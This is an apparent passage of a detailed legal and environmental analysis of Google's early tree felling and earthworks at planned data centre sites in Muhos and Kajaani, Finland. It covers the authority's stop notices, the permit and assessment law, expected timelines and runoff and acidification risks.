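A temporary track along an existing forest road, which the developer could remove in a few days, is arguably preparatory work. The case is weaker for a permanent road on an embankment, which needs culverts, changes the flow of water and influences where traffic and buildings will go. The Muhos road was also connected with the assessment, since Pohjois-Pohjanmaan ELY-keskus's statement on the EIA programme mentioned including the road connection in the project area. Building such a road early would settle part of the plan before the authority had seen the studies.

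#### Clear-felling with no building plan

A forest owner who wants to fell a mature stand and sell the timber must file a forest-use declaration under the Forest Act before felling, and must then grow a new forest on the land. There is no construction project to assess, and the 200-hectare rule does not apply because the trees are not permanently removed.

The forest will, however, take decades to grow back, so this work is not easy to undo. LVV's distinction is therefore useful only when a project already needs an assessment and the authority has to decide which work on the site can go ahead in the meantime. It is not a general test of whether felling is harmful or lawful.

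This example is also the most favourable to Google. Most of the land had been in commercial forestry, and a different owner could have felled parts of it without any assessment. A forestry company would have been less likely to fell the same 330 hectares in six months. An owner selling timber normally has little reason to clear seedlings and young forest, like those at Muhos, before the trees reach a useful size.

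#### The same felling, followed by stump removal and ditching

An owner may remove the stumps and dig ditches after felling. Neither step proves that the land is changing use, because forest owners sometimes lift stumps for fuel, and they drain peatland to help trees grow. The work is much harder to describe as forestry if the owner also strips the topsoil, levels the ground and does not replant.

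If the owner had no plan to build, whether an assessment was needed would depend mainly on the area cleared. Permanently removing the trees from more than 200 hectares would require one, even if the land then stood empty. For a smaller area, the authority could still require an assessment in an individual case if the effects were likely to be significant. In practice, the authority might not realise that the change was permanent until the trees were gone.

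At Muhos, Pohjois-Pohjanmaan ELY-keskus' *YVA-kuulutus* (2025) publicly announced the data centre assessment at least five months before felling began, so LVV did not have to infer the company's plans for the land from the stumps or ditches.

If the purpose of felling determines whether it counts as carrying out a project, that could encourage other developers to fell trees first and start the assessment afterwards. The 200-hectare rule limits this risk for the largest areas. On smaller sites, an authority would have to use evidence such as the land purchase, planning applications and grid agreements to decide whether an owner was already preparing a project.

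### Microsoft's sites in Espoo and Vihti

Microsoft is building data centres in Espoo and Vihti, in the Helsinki region, and went through the same type of assessment. Its pages for local residents allow a partial comparison of the timing.

| Site | Public meeting on the EIA programme | Start of clearing | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espoo | 22 May 2023 | September 2024 | 16 months |
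| Vihti | 6 June 2023 | September 2024 | 15 months |
| Otanmäki | 14 August 2025 | March 2026 | 7 months |
| Muhos | 8 October 2025 | March 2026 | 5 months |

Microsoft scheduled tree felling at Espoo for September 2024, soil stabilisation from October, and drilling, blasting and crushing from November. The work at Vihti included excavation, piling and rock crushing, according to Microsoft's *Vihti datacenter project updates*. The land use plan for the Vihti site had been legally approved in April 2023, before the assessment started. The city of Kajaani was still preparing the local detailed plan in September 2025.

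Microsoft used different names for similar work. It described the earthworks at Espoo as the beginning of construction and those at Vihti as preconstruction work. In its notification to the city of Kajaani, Tuike Finland described digging, filling and compaction as preparation for a future project. A test based on the effects of the work, like LVV's, does not depend on what the developer calls it.

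In 2023, Microsoft planned to present the EIA reports for its sites in 2024. If it kept to that timetable, the public could have seen the reports before clearing began in September 2024. Neither of Google's projects had reached the report stage when felling started. Microsoft's pages do not include the dates of the reasoned conclusions, which formally end the assessments, so they do not show whether the company waited for them.

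## Google's argument that it could start work

Google defended the early work on two legal grounds. The company believed that forest-use declarations under the Forest Act and section 109 of the Building Act allowed it to fell the trees and prepare the sites, Demokraatti reported on 29 October. Neither ground comes from the EIA Act, so the argument also needs a third step, which Google has mostly left unstated:

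1. Forest-use declarations entitled Tuike Finland to fell the trees.
2. Section 109 of the Building Act covered the other preparatory work.
3. The unfinished environmental impact assessments did not forbid either.

Felling at Muhos began in March, but Tuike Finland told LVV that the municipality's building control authority confirmed its notification in June. The company's stated case for the spring felling therefore depends only on the forest-use declarations under the Forest Act.

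### What Google said

On 17 September, Google's communications manager Michiel Sallaets told the news agency STT by email that the company had felled trees "fully in accordance with the requirements of the Forest Act". Sallaets denied that anyone had acted unlawfully at the sites, according to STT's story in Demokraatti. Sallaets also said that extensive nature surveys, done as part of land use planning and the impact assessments, had covered the whole area and ensured that valuable natural areas would be protected during the forestry work.

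Tuike Finland's reply to LVV arrived on 28 September. According to Demokraatti, the company said it had looked into the matter carefully before starting and found its approach fully lawful and appropriate. It cited the Forest Act and the Building Act. Peltonen wrote that *Helsingin Sanomat* described the reply as very general.

Google became more cautious in October. In the middle of the month it maintained that it had not deliberately done wrong, and its explanation reported on 29 October concerned what it had believed the law allowed. Both statements could be true even if Google had misread the law. *Google vastasi viranomaiselle* (Koskela, 2026) reported that Google had suspended the work by then, but complying with the notice did not necessarily mean that it accepted the agency's interpretation.

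### Forest-use declarations

Before felling, a landowner files a forest-use declaration to notify the Finnish Forest Centre (Suomen metsäkeskus), the public body that supervises compliance with the Forest Act, which areas they intend to fell and how. The Centre can check the plan against the Act, for example to see whether the felling would damage one of the small habitats the Act protects. It does not issue felling permits, and an owner who hears nothing during the notice period can normally start.

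A declaration can also bring in other authorities. In an unrelated case in central Finland, the regional ELY Centre received one because some of the planned felling was in or near a Natura 2000 site, part of the EU's network of protected areas, and a flying squirrel had been recorded close to one of the clear-cuts. Greenpeace asked the centre in May 2025 what it had done about the plan, and the centre inspected the forest the following month (Keski-Suomen ELY-keskus, 2025). Nobody in that exchange disputed that the owner had filed the declaration correctly, but the nature conservation questions were still open.

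#### Land leaving forestry

Landowners also use the declaration when they fell trees to convert forest to another use. Demokraatti reports that the notice for Otanmäki, which reached the Forest Centre in January 2026, was for this kind of felling. The area declared for such felling at Muhos was over 300 hectares. On this evidence, the company did not present the clearing to the Forest Centre as ordinary forestry, which counts in its favour.

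The Muhos declaration, which Google relies on for the right to fell trees, also creates a difficulty for the company. The declared area was well above the 200-hectare limit in the EIA Act and therefore pointed to the need for an assessment.

The Finnish Association for Nature Conservation based its allegation of unlawful felling on this limit. Hanna Halmeenpää, the association's board chair, said in September that the case showed gross incompetence by Tuike Finland, gross disregard for Finnish law, or both. The association asked LVV to open a case and demanded that construction at Muhos stop until the assessment was complete. Demokraatti's *Viranomainen pysäytti Googlen työmaat Muhoksella ja Kajaanissa* (2026) noted that the public broadcaster Yle also reported the suspicion that month.

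Halmeenpää offers only incompetence or disregard as explanations, which leaves out the possibility that a company took legal advice and got the law wrong. Her objection to the size of the felling is easier to verify because it depends on the declared area and the limit in the Act. It applies more clearly to Muhos than to Otanmäki, where LVV still had to check the area in September.

#### A court case on declarations and assessments

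Finland's Supreme Administrative Court dealt with a comparable conflict under nature conservation law in *KHO 2020:3* (2020), which involved a forest-use declaration. The available information could not rule out that felling would significantly affect the natural values of a Natura 2000 site. The court held that the ELY Centre should have prohibited the felling until the developer or landowner had completed the assessment that the Nature Conservation Act required.

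The case shows that a forest-use declaration does not exempt felling from an assessment duty in another Act. It does not decide the dispute over Google's sites, because it concerned a different type of assessment and the Nature Conservation Act contained a specific provision on prohibiting the work.

Google can therefore rely on the declarations only under the Forest Act. LVV did not allege a breach of that Act when it announced the stop notice, and the Act may well have required only a declaration for land-use change. To justify the felling, Google also has to show that no other law prevented it.

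### Section 109 of the Building Act

The Building Act, in force since the start of 2025, governs building permits and municipal building control. Google cites section 109 of the Act as the basis for preparatory work that the Forest Act does not cover, such as stripping topsoil and building site roads. STT's report of 29 October gives the section number but not the conditions that Google thought it had met.

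Tuike Finland relied on the June confirmation at Muhos, which suggests that it understood section 109 as letting a developer start preparation after notifying the authority, without first obtaining a building permit.

Eero Airaksinen, the municipality's building inspector, said he had not made any permit decision on Google's site, according to an account of *Helsingin Sanomat*'s reporting in October. This does not necessarily contradict the company, because an inspector can acknowledge a notification, and even reply that work may begin, without deciding on a permit.

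But such a reply gives a developer less protection than a permit. An authority has to examine a permit application and make a decision, which others can appeal. With a notification, the developer keeps more of the responsibility for judging whether the work is lawful. *Helsingin Sanomat* also reported that Google's representatives had pressured Airaksinen. If they did, the June confirmation is weaker evidence that the municipality had independently found the work lawful.

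According to Koskela (2026), in *Ympäristöjuristi*, an environmental lawyer has criticised Muhos on similar grounds, saying that the municipality had given way to Google's pressure and might itself have acted unlawfully. The criticism is mainly about the municipality's conduct rather than the meaning of section 109, but it matters to Google's argument because a building inspector can waive a requirement only if the law allows it.

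It is unsettled whether section 109 would have allowed this much preparation on a site with no other restrictions. Google has not publicly explained its reading in enough detail to show that earthworks over such a large area met the conditions. Another requirement in the same Act is a more immediate problem for the company.

### The landscape-work permit

A landscape-work permit (*maisematyölupa*) is a municipal permit for work that changes the landscape, such as felling trees or moving soil, where planning rules restrict it. Demokraatti reported that when LVV opened its inquiry on 18 September, it gave two reasons why the sites might need one.

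One reason was the master plan, the municipality's general plan for land use. A master plan can require a landscape-work permit for felling trees in the area it covers. Muhos had a partial master plan in force, and Kajaani had brought part of its plan into force. LVV did not say in the reported statement whether either plan required this permit.

The other reason was the local detailed plan, which sets out more precisely what can be built. Both municipalities had approved such plans for the data centres, but opponents had appealed to the administrative court, so a building ban was in force in both areas. According to LVV, under this ban, felling and earthworks that changed the landscape had required a permit from the day each municipality approved its plan.

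If LVV is right, neither of Google's grounds was enough by itself after that day. The felling would need a landscape-work permit even with a forest-use declaration, and the earthworks would need one even with a notification under section 109. Whether Google could fell trees before the plan's approval would depend on the master plan.

Google could argue that the clearing was needed to carry out the approved plan. The previous law, the Land Use and Building Act of 1999, exempted work needed to implement a plan and work with only minor effects. That argument is weaker while an appeal is pending, because the clearing would carry out a plan that the court may overturn before it comes into force.

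#### What happened to the permit at Muhos

The municipality of Muhos initially treated the work as needing a landscape-work permit. It asked LVV for a statement on the permit in April, and LVV replied in May. By 18 September, LVV had not heard of any decision.

LVV therefore asked the municipality whether it had left the application undecided on its own initiative and, if so, why. It also asked why building control had previously considered the permit necessary. Airaksinen later said that he had made no permit decision, which suggests that the application never led to a permit, at least from him.

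In the same month as the municipality's request, Tuike Finland asked LVV to rule on whether the felling needed an assessment. Demokraatti reported that the company wanted the authorities to be able to decide on permits for the investment without waiting for the assessment procedure. LVV replied in May that the normal procedure applied. In June, building control confirmed the notification.

The company and the municipality may have switched from a permit to a notification because the unfinished assessment blocked the permit. If the ban on permits before the reasoned conclusion covers landscape-work permits, Muhos could not lawfully have granted one in the summer of 2026, whereas a notification required no approval. The order of events does not prove this, and the municipality may have had another reason, but it does make it harder to argue that the notification was always the obvious procedure.

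#### Otanmäki and the court's decision in August

Less is known about permits for the felling at Otanmäki. In August, the city of Kajaani accepted a notification about noisy work there, but this was not a landscape-work permit. LVV's point about the building ban applied to both municipalities, and the city's decision on noise did not address it.

Kari (2026) reported on 10 August, in *Google aloitti maanrakennustyöt Muhoksen datakeskusalueella*, that earthworks had started at Muhos before the local detailed plan was final and that the administrative court had rejected a demand to suspend them. The work could continue, and Google could reasonably see the decision as a practical advantage.

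The decision gives limited support to the legal argument. A court can refuse to halt work temporarily without finding the work lawful, since it may only be deciding whether to intervene before it fully considers an appeal. The decision also came more than five weeks before LVV asked the municipality what had happened to the landscape-work permit.

### Ditches and the Water Act

Tuike Finland also altered ditches and culverts, so the Water Act applies. Under that Act, anyone planning more than minor ditching has to notify the supervising authority in advance. If the ditching could pollute a body of water, the developer needs a permit.

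The company submitted a drainage notification for Muhos. Demokraatti reported that in October LVV found that the methods described in the notification were not enough to show that the company could prevent and manage the effects on water. The work may therefore have needed a water permit, although the finding alone does not establish this.

Neither the Forest Act nor section 109 removes the requirements of the Water Act. Even if both of Google's grounds are correct, they therefore do not cover all of the work.

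The nature conservation association has taken a similar view of the whole case. One of its representatives, Mari Annala, suspected that Google had broken several laws at Muhos, according to Salmela and Pekki (2026), in *Luonnonsuojeluliiton Mari Annala epäilee, että Google on rikkonut jopa useita lakeja Muhoksella*. The association's North Ostrobothnia district had reported unauthorised felling to LVV in September. The association is a party to the dispute and its suspicion is not a finding, but LVV had already asked about the landscape-work permit under the Building Act and the assessment under the EIA Act, and it later questioned the ditching plans.

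### The unfinished assessments

The authorities' main reply to Google is that assessment duties come from separate legislation. According to Xinhua, they said this in response to the company's reliance on forestry law. The same reasoning applies to the Building Act, because a developer has to meet the requirements of every Act that covers the work.

Lupa- ja valvontavirasto based its stop notice on section 32(2) of the EIA Act. Under the agency's interpretation, the work could have to stop even if the forest-use declarations were valid and Google had read section 109 correctly.

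Google's best argument would be that the EIA Act's ban on early permits binds the authorities, so it does not stop a company from starting work that needs no permit. This has some force, because the Act does not list the preparatory measures that a developer must postpone. But the argument does not address the Act's separate rule on examining effects before taking significant measures. It also fails if the work needed a landscape-work permit or a water permit.

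#### The argument about timber sales

Tuike Finland gave LVV a more specific reason in its request of 30 April. According to Peltonen, the company used arguments prepared by the consultancy Ramboll to say that the 330 hectares of felling at Muhos did not need an assessment at the early stage of the project because it was not harvesting timber for sale.

The EIA Act's list of projects may explain this argument, because it places the permanent removal of trees among projects that extract or process natural resources. A company that does not intend to sell the wood could claim that clearing a building site is not extraction.

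However, somebody sold timber from the site, as Peltonen also reported. Sallaets said in September that Google would donate any income from what he called selective harvesting to local projects, but a donation would not change the fact that the timber was sold.

The argument would be weak even if all the wood had stayed on the site. Kaleva and Demokraatti both say the 200-hectare rule depends on the size of the area and on whether the trees are removed permanently. Felling has much the same effects on water, soil and animals whether the logs go to a sawmill or stay on the site.

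This argument is also in some tension with Google's later defence. In April, the company tried to distinguish the felling from timber production, but in September it cited the Forest Act to defend the same felling. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, since a forest-use declaration can cover land that is leaving forestry. But the later defence does not revive the argument that LVV rejected in May.

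LVV's reply also makes it harder for the company to argue that it made an honest mistake. In March, Tuike Finland might have believed that the declarations were sufficient. From May, it knew that the supervising authority considered an assessment necessary, partly because of the size of the felling. The company was entitled to disagree, but by continuing to fell trees until August it took the risk that the authority was right.

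#### The nature surveys

The surveys that Sallaets mentioned could have reduced the damage, because contractors could avoid a valuable mire or breeding pond if the company marked it before the machines arrived. The surveys were a normal part of preparing the assessment.

The environmental impact assessment (EIA) still had to be completed, and neither the public nor the supervising authority had yet seen an EIA report for either site. At Muhos, the ELY Centre had found gaps in the planned studies and asked for a survey of the black shale. A map of valuable habitats would not show how acid runoff from that rock might affect the river.

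Suomen luonnonsuojeluliitto's *Googlen datakeskussotkujen pyykkiä pestään vielä pitkään* (2026) also argues that Google identified the necessary permits and statements at the first stage of the projects but did not follow those processes. Tuike Finland's assessment programme for Otanmäki supports the first part of this criticism, since it listed permits the project would need and summarised the rule on examining effects before taking significant measures. The programme does not show how the company later decided that clearing the site fell outside that rule.

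#### Muhos and Kajaani

The argument that no assessment was needed before felling is weakest at Muhos. The 330 hectares felled there exceed the statutory limit unless Google can show that the area is not continuous or that the clearing is not permanent. Google's reported argument to LVV relied on neither point. Its plan to plant trees on 130 hectares could support a claim that part of the clearing is temporary. But even if all the planting were on felled land, about 200 hectares would remain, which is right at the limit.

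Google has a better case at Kajaani, where it said the felled area was below the limit. A court would probably reject Google's argument for both sites if it accepted LVV's view that the clearing was part of the data centre project. If the court instead held that the EIA Act restricts only permits and the largest fellings, Google could lose at Muhos but win at Kajaani, provided the work there did not need a landscape-work permit.

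## What kind of act the stop notice was

LVV issued two notices on 6 October, one for each site, and attached both to one press release. Each is titled *Kehotus ja kuuleminen* ("notice and hearing"). In each, LVV urged Tuike Finland to stop work and gave the company a chance to respond before the agency considered stronger measures.

### What LVV asked for

LVV wanted the work to stop immediately and allowed at most 17 days, until 23 October. It asked for a written explanation by 14 October and said it wanted to know in particular whether the company intended to comply. The reply was due nine days before the stopping deadline, so LVV would have had some time to prepare a binding order if the company had refused.

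The notices cover preparatory work that significantly changes the environment, such as felling, earthmoving and road building. LVV introduced these examples with the words "among other things", so the notices also cover unlisted work with the same effect, such as pulling up stumps across a large area.

The halt lasts until the environmental impact assessments are complete. LVV did not set a calendar date. Each site has its own notice and assessment, so the halt at one can presumably end before the halt at the other.

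### Section 32(2) of the EIA Act

LVV based both notices on section 32(2) of the EIA Act, a single sentence under which LVV guides and supervises the Act's implementation. The subsection does not mention notices, deadlines, suspending work or fines. Its current wording comes from an amending Act, Suomen säädöskokoelma's *Laki ympäristövaikutusten arviointimenettelystä annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The 2017 version gave the same task to the ELY Centres, each in its own region.

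A supervising agency can use such a provision to tell a company what it thinks the law requires. The provision is a weak basis for forcing a company to close a site. Finnish authorities need authority from an Act of Parliament to exercise public power over others, and this sentence gives LVV a task but no power to compel.

The Act's rule on timing is also less explicit than Tuike Finland's summary of it in the Otanmäki programme, which refers to measures that are significant for a project's effects. That phrase does not appear in the Act as enacted in 2017. Section 15 requires the developer to examine the effects as early as possible in the planning, while the alternatives are still open, and the assessment must be available when an authority decides on a permit (Suomen säädöskokoelma). LVV can reasonably argue that clearing a site closes off alternatives, but it would have to rely on the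 section's purpose, because there is no express ban on preparatory work.

### How a notice differs from an order, a fine and an injunction

These acts differ in who can use them and in what a company risks by ignoring them, but English-language reports often treat them as the same thing.

| Act | Who issues it | Can the company appeal? | What follows if the company ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice (*kehotus*) | The supervising authority, here LVV | As a rule no, but it can reply | No penalty for ignoring the notice itself; the authority can start administrative compulsion |
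| Binding order | An authority to which an Act gives that power | Yes, to an administrative court | The company breaches a legal duty, and the authority can enforce the order |
| Administrative compulsion (*hallintopakko*) | The same authority; this is the procedure for making and enforcing binding orders | Yes, against the decisions made in the procedure | The authority uses the means in the relevant Act, such as a conditional fine |
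| Conditional fine (*uhkasakko*) | The authority, which attaches it to an order | Yes, when the authority sets the fine and again when it demands payment | The authority orders the company to pay and can set a new fine |
| Court injunction | A court, normally at the request of a party | Sometimes, depending on the type of injunction | The authorities can enforce the court's decision |

A case on Tuomioistuimet.fi (2026), the Finnish courts' website, shows how a supervising authority moves from a notice to an order. An ELY Centre issued a notice calling for stormwater and a nearby ditch to be monitored after an industrial operation had closed. Nobody complied by the deadline, and the operator no longer existed. The centre then ordered the property's owner, Hymera Oy, to do the monitoring under section 175 of the Environmental Protection Act, and attached a conditional fine. Hymera asked the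 administrative court to overturn the order and the fine, and to suspend enforcement in the meantime.

In the Google case, LVV took only the first of these steps. It told Google that it would consider administrative compulsion if the company did not comply, and that it could back the procedure with a conditional fine if necessary, but it did not name an amount.

LVV issued the October notices on its own initiative as a supervising authority. It did not need a court's approval, and no court was involved. In the summer, private opponents had asked the administrative court to suspend the earthworks at Muhos as part of an appeal over the land use plan, but the court refused.

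### Whether LVV could have issued a binding order

The EIA Act does contain a power to stop work. Under section 35, LVV can order a developer to suspend a project until the assessment is complete, under threat of a fine. Ympäristöministeriö's *YVA-yhteysviranomaisen tukiaineisto* (2024), the environment ministry's guidance for supervising authorities, sets out the conditions:

- the project falls under the EIA Act
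- carrying it out does not require a permit, or a comparable decision, under another Act
- the developer has started to carry it out before the assessment is complete.

The second condition is a problem for LVV. Both data centres need several permits, including environmental and building permits. If "the project" means the data centre, section 35 does not seem to apply to either site.

The condition makes sense for most projects. If a developer needs a permit, the permit authority must refuse it until the reasoned conclusion is available, and LVV can appeal under section 34 against a permit that another authority grants without a proper assessment. Neither safeguard helps if the developer clears the land before applying for a permit. The Act therefore appears to leave a gap where a project needs permits but the early site work does not.

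LVV could try to close the gap at Muhos by treating the felling as a separate project under the 200-hectare rule. Google maintained that the felling needed only a forest-use declaration, which is not a permit, so the second condition would be met on the company's own reading of the law. Google could reply that it had finished felling in August, so there was nothing left to suspend. LVV would then have to show that stripping the soil and building roads were part of the same permanent change to the forest.

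At Kajaani this argument is much weaker, because Google puts the felled area below 200 hectares. LVV would have to persuade a court that section 35 covers preparatory work that needs no permit, even when the finished data centre needs one. That reading would serve the Act's purpose but is hard to reconcile with its wording.

Google could not easily defeat every form of compulsion with the same argument about the landscape-work permit. LVV suspected that the felling and earthworks needed this permit because of the building bans. If they did, section 35 is probably unavailable for that work, but the municipal building control authority could act against work done without a permit. If no permit was needed, Google avoids that problem but has a harder time resisting section 35.

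LVV said it would consider compulsion under either the EIA Act or "applicable special legislation", but did not say which special legislation it meant. The most likely candidates are the Environmental Protection Act, the Water Act and the Building Act, though each has its own conditions and might not cover all the work.

### Why LVV started with a notice

LVV explained that it primarily wanted the company to correct the situation voluntarily, so it had sent a notice and given the company an opportunity to be heard before any compulsion. An authority normally has to hear a party before it imposes an order with a conditional fine. By combining the notice with the hearing, LVV could ask for an immediate stop without first waiting for the company's reply.

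Uncertainty over section 35 may also have influenced the choice of a notice over a binding order, although LVV did not mention it. A company that receives a binding order can appeal and ask the court to suspend enforcement, as Hymera did. If Tuike Finland had won such a suspension, it could have kept working for months. A notice carried less legal risk for the agency, provided that the company obeyed it. But LVV obtained the halt without issuing a decision that a court could review, so the limits of section 35 remain unclear.

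#### Why reports call it an order

*Kehotus* has no exact everyday equivalent in English. "Request" sounds too weak for a letter with deadlines and a warning about fines. "Order" fits in a headline, and the notice looked like an order from outside because the machines stopped after the agency told the company to halt work.

Finnish journalists also used both terms, so translation is not the whole explanation. In *Googlen työmaiden keskeytys saattaa jatkua jopa talven yli*, published on 13 October, Kallio (2026) wrote in the introduction that LVV had ordered (*määräsi*) Google to stop and in the text that it had urged (*kehotti*) the company to do so. *Kehotti* is the correct verb. The difference would have mattered in practice if Google had refused, because LVV would have had to make a further decision before it could demand any money.

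### Google's answer and what was left to enforce

Kallio reported that work had stopped at both sites in the week of the notice, which ended on 11 October, 12 days before LVV's deadline for stopping. On 14 October, the last day for a reply, Google said it would continue the preparatory work at Muhos and Kajaani only after the assessments were complete (Rahko), which was the same end point LVV had set.

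After that answer, LVV had no reason to start compulsion over the halt itself, but it still had to check that the company kept its promise through the winter. The promise does not have the force of an order, so if work resumed early, LVV would have to begin the compulsion procedure then. It could do so faster than in October because it had already heard the company once, but it might need to hear the company again on a specific order and fine.

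During the halt, LVV allowed strictly necessary work at Muhos to manage water still running off the cleared ground. Construction there otherwise remained suspended until the assessment was complete, according to a report by the news agency STT that Kaleva published on 24 November.

The notices apply only to future work. LVV did not ask the company to replant the forest or put back the soil, and it imposed no penalty for the work already done. A conditional fine would not have penalised that work either, because it falls due only if a company disobeys an order after receiving it. A developer that clears a site and stops as soon as the authority objects therefore pays nothing under section 35.

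*Google raivasi suojelualuetta jo vuonna 2020* (Lilja, 2026) reports that Mari Annala of the regional nature conservation association was worried that a company could bypass environmental studies without sanctions. Annala also recalled that Google had cleared a protected area at Hamina in 2020 and had called it an accident caused by unclear planning maps. Her concern is well founded with respect to the EIA Act, which as passed in 2017 has no fine for a developer that has already started too early. Other laws may have penalties, and the police investigation at Muhos is separate from the notice.

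### How long the halt can last

Three steps remain at each site: Tuike Finland's EIA report, a hearing of 30 to 60 days, and LVV's reasoned conclusion, due within two months of the hearing. In October, LVV expected to receive both reports during 2026. As of early December, there was no published account of either being filed.

Hyperco Intelligence's planned data centre at Pyhäjoki is a useful guide to how long the last stages of an EIA take under the new agency, Lupa- ja valvontavirasto (LVV). Vuorela's EIA report for the project is dated 4 March 2026. According to LVV's *Perusteltu päätelmä* (2026), the hearing opened about two weeks later, on 19 March, and ran until 8 May. LVV gave its conclusion on 17 June, 40 days after the hearing closed and 15 weeks after the date of the report.

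#### Otanmäki

Tuike Finland planned to file the Otanmäki report at the end of 2026, when LVV also expected it. If it does, LVV could open the hearing in mid-January. The conclusion would come in late March 2027 if the hearing is as short as possible and the conclusion follows 40 days later, as at Pyhäjoki. The longest hearing, followed by the full two months, would delay it until mid-May.

#### Muhos

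If the Muhos report also arrives at the end of December, the same dates apply there. It may well arrive later, because the ELY Centre gave its statement on the Muhos programme ten weeks after the one for Otanmäki and found more gaps in the planned studies. If the company takes as long after the statement as it planned to for Otanmäki, it would file the Muhos report in mid-March 2027.

The table compares the planned date for Otanmäki with this slower estimate for Muhos. It allows two weeks for LVV to open each hearing.

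| | Otanmäki | Muhos, slower estimate |
|---|---|---|
| EIA report filed | End of December 2026 | Mid-March 2027 |
| Hearing opens | Mid-January 2027 | Late March 2027 |
| Hearing ends | Mid-February to mid-March | Late April to late May |
| Earliest restart, if LVV takes 40 days after a 30-day hearing | Late March 2027 | Early June 2027 |
| Latest date for the conclusion, after a 60-day hearing | Mid-May 2027 | Late July 2027 |
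| Length of the halt from 6 October | 5½ to 7½ months | 8 to 9½ months |

Every date depends on when the company files the report. If it files a month earlier than assumed, LVV could also finish a month earlier.

Kallio wrote in Kaleva that completing the assessments could easily take half a year and that the sites might stand idle until spring. Half a year from that article is mid-April 2027. A report filed at the end of December would lead to almost the same date if LVV worked as fast as it did for Pyhäjoki. The estimate is therefore realistic for Otanmäki, but for Muhos it depends on the company filing the report this year.

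Both calculations depend on LVV accepting the reports. If a report is too deficient for LVV to reach a conclusion, section 24 of the Act requires the agency to tell the developer what is missing. The developer then supplements the report, LVV holds another hearing of at least 30 days, and the two-month period for the conclusion starts again. This could easily add three or four months, or more if the company had to wait for the right season to repeat a nature survey. The risk seems greater at Muhos, where the company had to add studies of black shale, fish and birds of prey.

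### Permits after the halt

The end of an assessment removes LVV's reason for the halt and allows the authorities to decide on permits, but it does not give Google permission to build. The day before the notice, the environment minister, Sari Multala, had warned that the felling could slow the Muhos project (Leinonen 2026, *Ministeri HS:lle*).

If the appeals against the detailed plans are still pending next spring, the building bans will remain in force and Google may need a landscape-work permit before it can move soil again. The data centre buildings also need building permits, and an appeal against one of those could delay construction.

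The environmental permit mainly affects when a data centre can start operating. The permit LVV granted in October for a data centre in Lahti covers running the backup generators and storing their fuel. The company could therefore put up buildings before it has permission to run the generators, although few developers would want to spend that much without knowing the permit conditions.

Appeals against environmental permits go to the administrative court in Vaasa and can take a long time. The court's *Vaasan hallinto-oikeuden päätös ympäristönsuojelulain mukaisessa valitusasiassa* (2026) concerns a permit for Microsoft in Espoo. The court registered that appeal in 2025 and decided it on 23 June 2026, so it took at least almost six months. The losing side can seek a further appeal to the Supreme Administrative Court.

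A company with permission to start operations can begin before the courts have settled appeals against its environmental permit. In May 2026, LVV ruled on both a permit and such a permission for a data centre owned by Hetzner in Tuusula, north of Helsinki. The company itself appealed against the decision, as Vaasan hallinto-oikeus (2026) announced in July.

Water cooling would probably also require a water permit for the pipes, which air cooling would not. Google planned its first construction phase for 2027 and 2028, so it could still start building at Otanmäki in 2027 if the conclusion comes in the spring and the building permits follow quickly. At Muhos, a conclusion in July would leave only a few months of that year to get the permits and start building.

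## Water from the Muhos site and the criminal investigation

Tuike Finland stopped its machines at Muhos in October, but water kept running off the cleared ground. The runoff carries sediment, and the company's monitoring results also point to acidification, which has a different cause and is harder to stop. The police are investigating drainage and water management at the site.

### How clearing and ditching put sediment into streams

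In a forest, trees catch some of the rain and take up more through their roots, while moss and litter protect the soil. After felling, more water reaches the ground and runs off. If the developer also strips the topsoil, the water flows over bare earth and picks up loose particles. Ditches make this worse because they collect water from a wide area, erode their own beds and banks, and carry sediment past vegetation that would have trapped some of it.

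Ten millimetres of rain on 330 hectares comes to 33,000 cubic metres of water, although some of it soaks into the ground or evaporates.

The usual remedy is a settling basin, where the water slows and the particles sink. By Stokes' law, a small particle sinks in still water at a speed proportional to the square of its diameter. In water at 10°C, a grain of silt 0.02 millimetres across sinks one metre in about an hour. A clay particle a tenth as wide takes a hundred times as long, or about four days. A basin that works in ordinary rain can therefore fail in a downpour, when the water passes through too quickly for the finest particles to settle.

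The Geological Survey of Finland told Pohjois-Pohjanmaan ELY-keskus in 2025 that the soil at Muhos is mainly sandy till, a mixture of grain sizes left by glaciers. The sand settles quickly in water, but the finer grains can travel a long way.

Muddy water is the most visible effect, but Björn Klöve, professor of water engineering at the University of Oulu, said it matters less than the kind of soil the work exposes, where the water goes and what kind of water body receives it, in an interview by Aitoaho (2026), *Datakeskuksen työmaa samensi Muhoksen vedet*. The Oulujoki has an average flow of around 250 cubic metres a second. If all 33,000 cubic metres from the example above reached it in one day, they would make up less than 0.2% of that day's flow. A small stream between the site and the river would have far less water to dilute the same sediment.

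### How drained soil can make water acidic

Acid sulphate soils contain iron sulphides. In Finland they are mostly old seabed sediments, which rose above sea level as the land lifted after the last ice age. The sulphides do little harm as long as the ground is waterlogged, because hardly any oxygen reaches them. Ditching lowers the water table and lets air in. For pyrite, a common iron sulphide, the overall reaction is:

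4 FeS₂ + 15 O₂ + 14 H₂O → 4 Fe(OH)₃ + 8 H₂SO₄

Pyrite, oxygen and water react to form a rust-coloured iron compound and sulphuric acid. One kilogram of pyrite can produce about 1.6 kilograms of acid. The acid dissolves aluminium and other metals in the soil, and these metals can harm fish more than the acidity itself.

The acid often reaches streams some time after the digging, because it builds up in the soil during dry weather until heavy rain or melting snow washes it out. The exposed soil can keep reacting with air for years, until someone raises the water table again or the sulphides run out. A settling basin does not help much, since the acid is dissolved in the water. Developers can limit the acid by keeping sulphide-bearing soil wet, covering it or treating it with lime.

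Black shale can have the same effect, especially after quarrying and crushing, which expose much more of the rock surface.

Runoff can also be acidic without sulphides, because peat releases organic acids. Much of the Muhos site was drained peatland before Google bought it, so a fall in pH does not by itself show where the acid comes from. Sulphate and metal concentrations would help to distinguish the causes, because oxidising sulphides raise both, while peat mainly adds organic matter and colours the water brown.

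### Whether there are acid sulphate soils at Muhos

The assessment documents show that acid sulphate soils occur near the site, but do not establish that there are any on it. Sandy till is also not typical of these soils, which in Finland are mostly clay, silt or mud.

The evidence for black shale is stronger but still indirect. The Geological Survey inferred a deposit in the middle of the site from an electromagnetic map. Black shale can show up on such maps because it conducts electricity better than most surrounding rock, but the maps do not measure its sulphur content. The main rock type on the site is mica schist, with some veins of granite.

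The regional environmental authority in Oulu said the company should treat black shale like acid sulphate soils, and that stockpiling shale with a high sulphur content requires an environmental permit. There is no published report that the company stockpiled such shale.

In November 2025, Pohjois-Pohjanmaan ELY-keskus recommended maps of shale and acid sulphate soils. These belong in the EIA report, which is not yet public, so it is unclear whether anyone mapped the shale before the digging, as the Geological Survey had asked.

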